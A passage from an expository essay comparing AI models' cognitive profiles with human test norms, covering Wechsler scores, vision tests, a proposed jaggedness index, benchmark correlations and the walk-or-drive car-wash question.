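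## How uneven AI systems are on tests with human norms

Psychologists have given AI systems the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the same kind of test on which Christopher had a gap of 46 points. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) used its fourth edition to test ten models, six of which could process pictures as well as text.

### The Wechsler scores

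The researchers, most of them at Google, turned the test's questions into prompts and followed the manual's instructions as closely as they could. Two clinical psychologists shared the scoring, and the team compared the results with the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

They replaced Block Design, in which people arrange real cubes to match a pattern, with another visual subtest. They also left out the subtests that measure processing speed, because they saw no way to give them to a model and keep the comparison with people valid. Without the speed subtests, nobody can calculate an overall IQ.

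Three index scores remain, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 among people. Verbal comprehension covers word meanings, general knowledge and explaining how two things are alike. Working memory covers repeating and reordering strings of digits and letters, and arithmetic without paper. Perceptual reasoning covers visual puzzles, such as completing a pattern or finding what is missing from a picture. The six models that could take all three parts scored as follows:

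| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Verbal minus perceptual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Goldfish | 141 | 145 | 52 | 89 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 64 |

These models are all old, so their scores describe AI systems as they were in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best verbal score, at the 99.9th percentile. It also had by far the best perceptual score, but that was only at the 10th percentile.

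If the two indexes correlate at r = 0.6 and the gap between them is normally distributed, about 1 person in 540,000 has a gap of at least 64 points in either direction. At that correlation, the gap has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2(1 − 0.6)), or 13.4 points, so Claude's 64-point gap is 4.8 standard deviations.

The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, but the test's norms allow a rough check. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report that 3.0 percent of the norming sample scored at least 25 points higher on working memory than on verbal comprehension, close to the 3.1 percent that would be expected with a correlation of 0.6. But this check uses a different pair of indexes from the one considered here, and the estimate for that pair is very sensitive to the correlation. The gap would occur in 1 person in 50,000 if the correlation were 0.5 and in 1 in 28 million if it were 0.7.

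The norms also include a direct figure for the gap between the verbal and perceptual indexes. According to Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, 0.2 percent of the norming sample had a gap as large as Claude's. They give the same percentage for Gemini Goldfish's gap of 89 points, so it can only be an upper bound. The sample of 2,200 people was far too small to show how rare a gap is if it occurs in one person in half a million.

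Carroll, Odland and colleagues (2011) point out in *Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population* that published rates for the Wechsler scale apply to a single comparison, whereas psychologists usually make several. Three indexes make three pairs, which could at most roughly triple the chance of finding a gap as large as Claude's, to about 1 in 180,000. Such a gap would still be extremely rare in a healthy person.

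Such a gap would be less extraordinary in a patient. Someone with a verbal score of 145 who lost the ability to interpret pictures after a stroke might keep the 145 and score far below 81 on the visual puzzles. Christopher's performance score of 52 was about as low as most of the models' perceptual scores, although the older edition of the test he took divides the abilities differently. His gap was narrower than theirs mainly because his verbal score of 98 was average. The scores show that these models were far more uneven than healthy adults, but not that they were more uneven than any human being has ever been.

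Among people who score 145 on verbal comprehension, the average perceptual score should be about 127 if the correlation is 0.6, and only about 1 in 16,000 should score 81 or lower. The other five models fell even further below what their verbal scores would predict in a person. Anyone who had used verbal scores to predict perceptual scores in this way would have overestimated all six models. Because the errors were all in the same direction, someone who had tested one model could have made a good guess about the rest.

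GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus scored 150 on working memory and 50 on perceptual reasoning. *Comparing Intellectual and Memory Abilities of Older Autistic Adults* notes that index scores run only from 50 to 150, so the gap between the models' abilities may be wider than the test can measure.

Gemini Nano, a small text-only model, had the strangest gap. It could repeat nine digits in order, the longest string in the test, but could reverse no more than three. Fewer than 1 person in 1,000 has a difference that large between the two scores. Reversing digits is hard for people because they have to hold the digits in mind while doing it, whereas Gemini Nano had them in its prompt the whole time.

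### Fifty-one tests of vision

A low score for perceptual reasoning could come from bad reasoning or bad perception. Between August and November 2024, two vision researchers in Auckland gave 51 vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These tests better separate the two causes because most require little reasoning. Tasks include judging which of two lines is longer, deciding whether two shapes are the same, and naming the object in a drawing.

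The researchers took 29 of the tests from batteries for patients and 22 from a collection based on well-known experiments in psychology. They sent every picture as a separate request, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Published norms existed for 24 tests, and for the other 27 the researchers recruited 60 adults online.

Clinicians often regard a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy mean as a sign of impairment. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each impaired on 18 of the 50 tests for which a standard deviation was available, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. If scores are normally distributed, a healthy person would score that low on about one of the 50 tests on average. Each model also scored more than two standard deviations above the mean on one or two tests.

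The number of impairments calls for some caution, because a few mistakes can look extreme on a test that nearly everyone finds easy, as with the miscounted mugs, and some of the tests had only five pictures. But the failures follow a pattern that chance would not produce. The models matched or slightly outdid people at naming ordinary objects, including objects drawn in outline or seen from different angles. They did much worse at comparing lengths, sizes and orientations, and at tasks in which one shape covered part of another. They named letters as well as people did when the letters stood apart, but far less well when the letters overlapped.

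Most people would put these tasks in the opposite order of difficulty, because it seems that one must see the lines of a drawing before recognising what it shows. The patient H.J.A. was roughly the reverse of the models, since he could copy drawings of objects that he could not recognise. Other patients resemble the models more closely. *Object recognition without knowledge of object orientation* (1995), by Oliver Turnbull, Keith Laws and Rosaleen McCarthy, describes one who could still recognise objects but no longer knew which way up they belonged. This deficit is much narrower than the models', but it shows that people can also lose a seemingly more basic visual ability and still recognise objects.

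The three models come from different companies, but their profiles across the 51 tests were similar, with a correlation above 0.79 between any two. This makes the result less likely to be an accident of one company's product and suggests a shared cause, such as training on pictures with captions that rarely mention the length of a line. Because the models were built in similar ways from similar data, they are closer to one case than to three independent ones, and the 18 deficits they share are less remarkable than the same deficits would be in three unrelated patients.

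### Results from 2026

Hardly anyone has measured whether newer systems have become less uneven by human standards. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) report the Wechsler scores of 2024-era models and conclude that the hardest items on human tests are too easy, and the easiest too hard, to track further progress. They therefore wrote new tests for later models, with strings of up to 1,600 items to remember, whereas the Wechsler scale stops at eight or nine. They scaled these tests to the performance of models, so the results cannot be used to compare a model with people.

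The most detailed profiles of newer systems have the same limitation. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) wanted to help employers decide which tasks to give to AI. They collected 19,535 questions from existing tests and had two language models rate the level of various abilities each question required, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very high). They then estimated each system's level on eight abilities from the questions it got right and wrong.

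They did this for six systems from Google and OpenAI, the strongest of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro. General knowledge averaged highest, at 5.59, while language and social understanding averaged about 4. Planning averaged 1.99. Object permanence, the ability to keep track of objects that are out of sight, was lowest at 0.29. Scores varied more between the abilities of any one system than between systems, much as in the Auckland tests.

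The gap between 5.59 and 0.29 does not measure how uneven these systems are, because Prunty and colleagues defined the levels separately for each ability and do not assume that level 4 in one is equivalent to level 4 in another. They considered roughly how many people would reach each level when they wrote the descriptions, but they do not claim that the levels match actual shares of the population. An ordinary office worker might have an equally uneven profile on this scale. The top of the profile is also uncertain, because no question demanded more than about level 4 of any ability.

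*AwarenessBench* (2026) tested people as well as models. The best model outscored all three groups of human participants on 9 of 13 cognitive functions, and models were weakest at judging their own thinking. The paper also reports an average score range of 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models, and presents this as evidence that people perform more stably. But the human figure compares group averages, which hide most of the differences between people, while the model figure compares individual systems of very different quality. Testing range would require comparing each participant's scores across the 13 functions with each model's.

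Newer models have also been given tests designed for patients. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when the examiner changes it without saying so. People with damage to the front of the brain often keep using the old rule. GPT-5 never did so on the easiest written version, and it sorted 84 percent of the cards correctly. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because nobody can know that the rule has changed until a sort is marked wrong. Whether 84 percent is a high or low score therefore depends on how people do on the same version.

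*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes the comparison that is needed. AI systems and a sample of people would take the same tests of ten mental faculties, which would show where each system ranks among the people on each faculty. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical. For now, the best evidence on the range of AI systems' abilities comes from models that are two years old. Kelly and colleagues' exam suggests that models were still weak in vision in November 2026, though its questions were chosen to make models fail.

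### The jaggedness index

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a single number to express how uneven a model is. They hope developers will publish this number, along with the profile it is based on, so that users know what to expect.

The calculation starts with the model's z-score for each task. Any z-score above 3 then counts as 3, and any below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-scores that result:

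J = √(average of (z − z̄)²)

where z̄ is the model's average z-score. A model that is equally far above people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them. The highest possible index is 3, for a model that reaches +3 on half the tasks and −3 on the other half.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

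| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Jaggedness index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: score (z-score) | 13.20 (1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: score (z-score) | 14.25 (2.29) | 75% (0.47) | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. The index fell from one model to the next because Gemini improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics. Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the index rather than to assess either model.

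The average human has a z-score of 0 on every task by definition, so any index above 0, including 1.50, is high by comparison. Morris and colleagues say they use averages as the baseline because individual people are uneven. That makes sense for their purpose, since a user wants to know where a model departs from what people can typically do. But to find out whether a model is more uneven than a person, one has to calculate the index for individual people as well.

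If scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.3, the distance between a person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of 1.18, and half of all people have an index above 0.4. About 12 percent of people would exceed Gemini 3 Pro's index of 0.91, and about 1 percent would exceed Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. A person as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro would be unusual, but a large school would have several such pupils.

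The index also depends on the number of tasks, so an index from two tasks can't be compared with one from fifty, even for the same model. As the number of tasks grows, a typical person's index approaches √(1 − r), or 0.84 if all the tasks correlate at 0.3. An index of 0.91 across fifty tasks would be fairly ordinary, while 1.50 would be practically impossible in a healthy person.

These figures use the paper's z-scores without adjustment, although its two human baselines differ. The mathematics baseline is people who sit the AIME, who have already done well in an earlier contest, while the puzzle baseline is a more general sample. Measured against all adults, both Gemini models would surely reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indexes would be about 2.0 and 1.3 instead of 1.50 and 0.91.

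The limit causes more trouble, because it removes the scores at issue in the dispute about AI systems and people. Morris and colleagues introduced it because a superhuman score on one task could otherwise outweigh all the others, and because a task that no human can do has no usable z-score. They admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. S.F., the student who trained his memory, had a digit span some 50 standard deviations above the mean, but the index would count it as 3. His letter span was near the mean, so his index would be 1.5, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

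Because of the limit, the index can fall while a model becomes more uneven. For example, a model might be 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 2 below them at another, which makes its index 2.5. Its successor is 8 above at the first task and 1 below at the second. The real gap has grown from 5 to 9, but the index has fallen to 2.0 because the limit counts the 8 as a 3.

Still, the index can be useful if it is properly compared with people's, and the Wechsler scores allow that comparison. Subtest scores run from 1 to 19, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so no score can be more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11 subtests give an index of about 2.2. If every pair of subtests correlates at 0.5 among people, a typical person's index is about 0.7, and fewer than 1 person in 10,000 would exceed 1.3.

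Most, but not all, of Claude's index comes from the difference between text and pictures. Within perceptual reasoning, Claude was exactly average at puzzles about balancing scales and in the lowest 0.1 percent at noticing what was missing from a picture.

### Whether human tests are valid for AI systems

All these comparisons assume that a test measures the same ability in a model as it does in a person. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to stop testing AI with human tests, objects that nobody may assume this without checking. Psychologists call the property in question measurement invariance. They often describe a person's score on a question like this:

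score = starting point + weight × ability + noise

Each question has a starting point, which reflects how easy it is, and a weight, which reflects how strongly the answer depends on the ability. Strong measurement invariance requires both to be the same in the two groups being compared. If a question was in the models' training data, it is easier for them than for people of equal ability. Its starting point is then higher for models, so a model and a person with the same score do not have the same ability.

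Personality questionnaires provide good evidence of such differences. *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Questionnaires usually contain statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Among the models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with its opposite. Response biases accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's, so personality scores calculated from the models' answers mean very little.

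Ability tests are less vulnerable to this problem because they have right answers, and a model cannot define a word correctly just by giving an agreeable answer. But they have other problems, which affect some Wechsler scores much more than others.

The objection is strongest for the working memory scores. An examiner reads the digits aloud to a person, who then has to remember them. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that converting some tasks to text gave the models an advantage, since they could refer back to the whole prompt while answering. A person who could read the digits off a card would also score 150 for repeating them, but psychologists wouldn't count that as memory. The objection seems decisive to me here, so the gaps of up to 100 points between working memory and perceptual reasoning are of little use for comparing the models with people.

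The verbal scores are harder to judge. Prunty and colleagues warn that standard psychological tests are short and that they, or close variants, probably appeared in models' training data. If this familiarity raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verbal comprehension score from 115 to 145, the gap between its high and low scores would really be 34 points, not 64. About 1 person in 90 has a gap that wide. The claim that Claude was more uneven than healthy people therefore depends on both scores reflecting real ability.

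Familiarity with the tests cannot explain the failures in vision, because it would raise scores. It also cannot easily explain the good scores in Auckland, since most of the pictures were newly generated or scanned from batteries that are not available online. Poorly worded prompts could lower a model's score, and the researchers used fixed prompts without looking for the ones that worked best. But the same kinds of prompt produced good results for whole objects and poor results for overlapping shapes, so wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

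Defenders of human tests can also reply that the remedy is a better test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) accepts that comparing the average scores of people and models requires measurement invariance, and that human questionnaires often lose their validity when models answer them. It recommends redesigning the tests for AI systems rather than giving up on the abilities or traits they are meant to measure. It also recommends investigating how a model arrives at its answers, since it may get them right without using the ability being tested.

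People take such routes too. When S.F. turned digits into running times, his digit span stopped measuring what it measures in everyone else, so researchers could not use it to predict his span for letters. Measurement invariance also fails between human populations. *GYROval* notes that a widely used index of people's values does not measure the same thing across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the strict requirement of invariance altogether. If psychologists applied that requirement to every comparison, they would have to discard many of their comparisons between people.

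The degree of invariance needed depends on the conclusion. Claiming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the perceptual reasoning of a person at the 10th percentile would require showing that the visual puzzles draw on the same ability in both. Predicting the model's mistakes requires less invariance, because a model that cannot find what is missing from a drawing in the Wechsler test will probably overlook similar things in a user's photographs, even if the test draws on a different ability in people.

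## Whether abilities rise and fall together in AI systems as they do in people

The Wechsler scores show that a model can be far above the average person at one thing and far below at another, but not whether its score on one test helps to predict its score on the next. In her essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that in humans one kind of skill can often predict "abilities at similar skills", but in AI it cannot.

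Her sentence could mean that models that beat their rivals at mathematics are no more likely to beat them at coding. It could also mean that we can't safely infer one of a model's abilities from another. For example, a model that does mathematics better than nearly everyone might be unable to read a simple chart. Arguments about jaggedness tend to treat these two claims as one, although one can be true while the other is false.

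### Correlations among people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and also tended to be better at telling musical notes apart. Later researchers found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in almost every collection of mental tests they tried.

The general factor condenses these correlations into one number per person. It is a weighted average of the person's test scores, with weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between people across all the tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites two standard works for the usual result, which is that this one number accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance. If every pair of n tests correlates at r, then

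share of variance = r + (1 − r) / n

With ten tests, shares of 40 and 60 percent correspond to average correlations of about 0.33 and 0.56. A person's result on one test therefore helps predict their other results, but roughly half of the variation is specific to particular tests, which is enough to allow the wide gaps that Schretlen found in healthy adults.

### Correlations among models

Researchers can apply the same analysis to AI by using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers compare models. One of the earliest attempts, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found that the correlations were mostly positive but that it took three factors to describe them well: comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting text. *Evidence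 of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a strong general factor that correlated with each of 12 tests at between 0.64 and 0.96.

Later analyses agree. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that one dimension dominates the results of dozens of benchmarks. Its figure is rougher than the others because it had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. Sha and Zhao (2026) reached a similar result in *BenchScope* using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the individual answers on the same leaderboard and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark.

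| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance | Average correlation between tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, for comparison | | 10 | 40–60% | 0.33–0.56 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 0.66 |
| Epoch AI | not given | up to 39 | about 50% | 0.5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 0.75 |
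| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 0.88 |

The correlations in the last column, except Burnell's, are estimates from the share of variance. They suggest that abilities correlate at least as strongly among models as among people.

Mitchell's remark is about similar skills, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* also covers. Among 15 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark. Mitchell's sentence is wrong as a claim about how models compare with one another.

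### Perfectly correlated and very uneven

However, a correlation says nothing about how far apart two sets of scores are. Suppose three models have these z-scores, measured against human norms:

| | Language | Vision | Gap | Best guess for vision in a person with this language score, if r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1 | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 2 | −2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Model C | 3 | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |

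Language and vision correlate perfectly across these models, because each step up in one comes with an equal step up in the other. Yet every model scores 4 standard deviations lower in vision than in language, so subtracting 4 from its language score predicts its vision score exactly. Someone who knew only how these abilities relate in people would halve the language score instead, and would overestimate every vision score by 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations.

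A model's abilities can also be even without being correlated across models. If three models have language scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and vision scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 2.1, each model's two scores are nearly equal, but the correlation between language and vision scores is zero.

The Wechsler scores from 2024 closely resemble the table. Across the six models that took all three parts, verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning correlate at 0.49, close to the 0.6 assumed for people. Six models are too few to estimate a correlation well, and three of them got the lowest possible perceptual score. But all six scored at least 64 points lower on the visual puzzles than on the verbal questions, so the correlation was fairly ordinary even though gaps this large are almost unknown in healthy people.

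Human dissociations can coexist with the positive manifold for the same reason. Suppose language and arithmetic correlate at 0.5 among 10,000 people, and we add twenty patients. Ten are like Varley's three men, with average arithmetic but language 5 standard deviations below the mean, and ten are like C.G., with the reverse. The correlation falls only to 0.49. Even a group made up entirely of patients like Varley's could show a strong correlation if those with larger injuries did worse at both, though each patient would still be far better at arithmetic than at language.

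### People and models on one scale

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. The further a model's capability lies above a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its predicted score on that benchmark. Epoch AI now applies the method to 59 benchmarks and reports index scores for 264 models. A single scale works well for this purpose because models that are better at one thing are mostly better at the rest.

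Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place people on the same scale as AI models, but the scale stopped working. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that most people get nearly everything right on puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do no better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, so no single ranking of the tests by difficulty fits both groups.

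The researchers therefore gave every model and every group of people four scores instead of one. In scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models ranked above all nine human groups, including committees of experts. In abstract puzzles, they were probably better than average people but worse than experts. These estimates are uncertain because only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. In four of the ten runs of the analysis, the best models did worse than average people on the puzzles. The main difficulty doesn't depend on the estimates, though, because the raw scores also show that people and models find different benchmarks hard.

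*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports how ten models did on three tests, each with several versions that used text or pictures and varied in difficulty. Models with higher overall scores also did better on standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.86. But most models differed from people in which versions they did worse on. Two people's patterns of strengths and weaknesses across versions typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's patterns correlated with people's at 0.72 and 0.79, while the other eight models' correlations were near zero or negative.

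One test requires searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the empty ones. People did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. The human sample was only 11 people, so the exact correlations deserve little weight. Still, the two most human-like models were also the strongest of the ten, which suggests that an inhuman profile is not a fixed feature of language models.

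### Why models' abilities correlate

Progress from one generation of models to the next could by itself make their scores on different tests correlate. Psychologists avoid the same problem by comparing children of about the same age. Many analyses of AI combine models released years apart, and according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, such models differ on almost any task.

Krakauer tried to correct for progress over time. In his data, release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. That would produce correlations of around 0.6 even if the scores of models released at the same time were unrelated. When he removed the trend over time, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, which still implies an average correlation of about 0.7. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the correlation.

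Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers release models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent among those from September 2024 onwards. But the later group has only four models, and four models with random scores on four tests would give a figure of about 60 percent on average. The fall may be real, but these figures can't show it, and Krakauer calls the evidence provisional.

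The size of models, as well as their age, affects how their scores correlate. Across all 4,576 models in Sha and Zhao's data, scores on competition mathematics correlate at about 0.5 with scores on MuSR, a set of long puzzles such as murder mysteries. Within a selected group of 188 models, the correlation is −0.64. Sha and Zhao's explanation is that larger models do better on both tests, which hides a trade-off between them. They caution that the negative correlation is specific to that group. Hardy and colleagues found a similar trade-off on the same leaderboard. Models with one kind of training were much better at following instructions but did worse on the part of MuSR performance that the general factor does not explain.

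The general factor can still be real despite these results. If larger networks are better at most things because they are larger, then size explains the general factor, much as the psychologist Arthur Jensen tried to explain the human one by the efficiency of people's brains. Selecting a narrow group weakens correlations among people too. Students at a very selective university differ less in general ability than people in the wider population do, so their verbal and mathematical scores correlate less.

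Another objection is that developers may create the correlations themselves. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the many abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all.

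Epoch AI finds weak evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest dimension of its data, which is small and barely distinguishable from chance. Models that score high on this dimension are good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this did not by itself make its models exceptional at mathematics. Mitchell quotes a much broader judgement by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

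But the human general factor may not come from a single ability either. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests will correlate positively if each draws on a large sample of many small, independent abilities, because the samples overlap. Practising one task doesn't reliably make people better at others, as S.F.'s letter span showed. Schools also teach the same pupils many subjects at once, somewhat as developers train the same model on many tasks. So neither a lack of transfer nor a general factor that depends on training would be enough to set AI systems apart from people.

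The difference between the two worlds matters most for tasks that developers haven't thought about. If the correlations depend on developers' choices, they might not extend beyond the skills developers train and test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* offers a hint of this. Models' scores on its picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract reasoning, correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. But with ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. Psychologists also choose which abilities to test, and some they usually leave out, such as recognising faces, correlate only weakly with IQ.

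Finally, models are not independent of one another the way people in a sample are supposed to be. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few original models. Counting them separately makes the results look more precise than they are and gives the most copied models too much influence. It probably doesn't create the correlations, since Krakauer found them among 19 major releases from several companies.

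However, all of those releases were language models. Correlations between abilities would be much weaker in a sample that also included chess programs, pocket calculators and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. The positive manifold therefore describes language models rather than AI systems in general.

### What remains of Mitchell's claim

One of Mitchell's own examples shows a weakness that correlations between benchmarks cannot detect. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to word problems, and models did substantially worse on them than on the originals. A problem about picking kiwis, for example, mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't change how many there are. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so two benchmarks could correlate perfectly across models even if nobody could predict which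 questions a given model would get wrong. Mitchell's claim may therefore be right about individual problems, even though it is wrong about benchmarks.

Experience with other people can be a poor basis for inferring what a single language model can do. A model's rank among models on one test is a good guide to its rank on another, but how it compares with people on one test can be a very poor guide to how it compares with them on another, as the verbal and visual scores of all six models on the Wechsler test show.

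That falls short of the clearest case of a difference in kind, in which a system's first score would give no information about its second. These errors also all leaned the same way, so people can learn to correct for them, at least until developers change how they train their models.

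## Failing easy tasks while passing hard ones

Two models can have the same benchmark score but get quite different questions right. One might miss the hardest questions, as a person with that score probably would, while the other misses the easiest. The difficulty-order test checks whether a model misses easy questions while getting harder ones of the same sort right.

### Walk or drive

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon posted that he had asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, given that he wanted to wash his car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, even though he would need to have the car with him to wash it there, as Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

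In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich used his company Opper's software to ask each model whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and why. On a single try, 42 chose walking, mostly because it saves fuel over such a short distance. Over ten tries each, five models correctly chose driving every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still chose walking. Two of Perplexity's models chose driving on the first try, but argued that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than the drive.

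Wunderlich also had a polling company ask 10,000 people, and only 71.5 percent said to drive. Some presumably clicked without reading, but even if one in five chose at random, about 23 percent of the rest must have preferred walking. If we measure a question's difficulty by how many people get it right, this one isn't trivial, at least for people who see two buttons and have little reason to take care. It is harder to find a human parallel for the 33 models that failed ten times out of ten, because the poll can't show whether anyone would keep giving the wrong answer.

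Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated what such answers depend on. They used seven open models, which let researchers read the probability of each possible next word, and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, distance would make no difference to the car-wash answer. Two of the models show what happened instead:

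| | Odds on walking, coffee shop 10 m away | Odds on walking, car wash 10 m away | Shortest distance tested at which driving wins, coffee shop | The same, car wash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,400 to 1 | 130 to 1 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 8 | 500 m | 10 m |

In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the car wash lowered it by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B got the question right only because it had little preference for walking to begin with. The result also depends on the procedure, since the same model was right once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test, which made models write out a reason.

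Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question to see which mattered more. Changing the distance to 100 kilometres affected the six failing models 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the errand to buying a coffee. However, 100 kilometres is an extreme change. With vaguer phrases, such as "not far from my home", the ratio was between 1.2 and 19. The researchers treat the comparison as qualitative and rely on the distance curves.

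A model can also answer correctly because it tends to choose the more cautious option. To detect this, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reverses the sensible choice. Human raters chose the more demanding option 96 percent of the time when it was necessary and 10 percent of the time when it was not. Ten models chose it 80 to 100 percent of the time when it was necessary, but also 12 to 39 percent of the time when it was not. The raters' results overstate their accuracy, because the researchers used the raters' agreement to decide which pairs to keep. The original car-wash scenario was apparently dropped, since its code is listed among those that failed the checks even after a rewrite.

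The models' errors followed a pattern that the raters' answers did not. On questions like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination, the models chose the necessary option 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 percent on questions with other hidden requirements. People found all of these questions easy. The models were therefore weaker on one type of easy question, but this is not yet evidence that they pass harder questions of the same type.

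*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for this failure. Walking is usually the sensible way to reach a nearby destination, and models have learned this from millions of examples. They also have the information that a car must be present to be washed, but they fail to use it when the usual pattern favors walking.

### Anagrams, additions and kiwis

Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues compared easy and hard items directly in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested several generations of models on addition, anagrams, and questions about geography and science, and ranked the items by how hard people expect them to be. Addition, for instance, gets harder with more carries, and anagrams with more letters.

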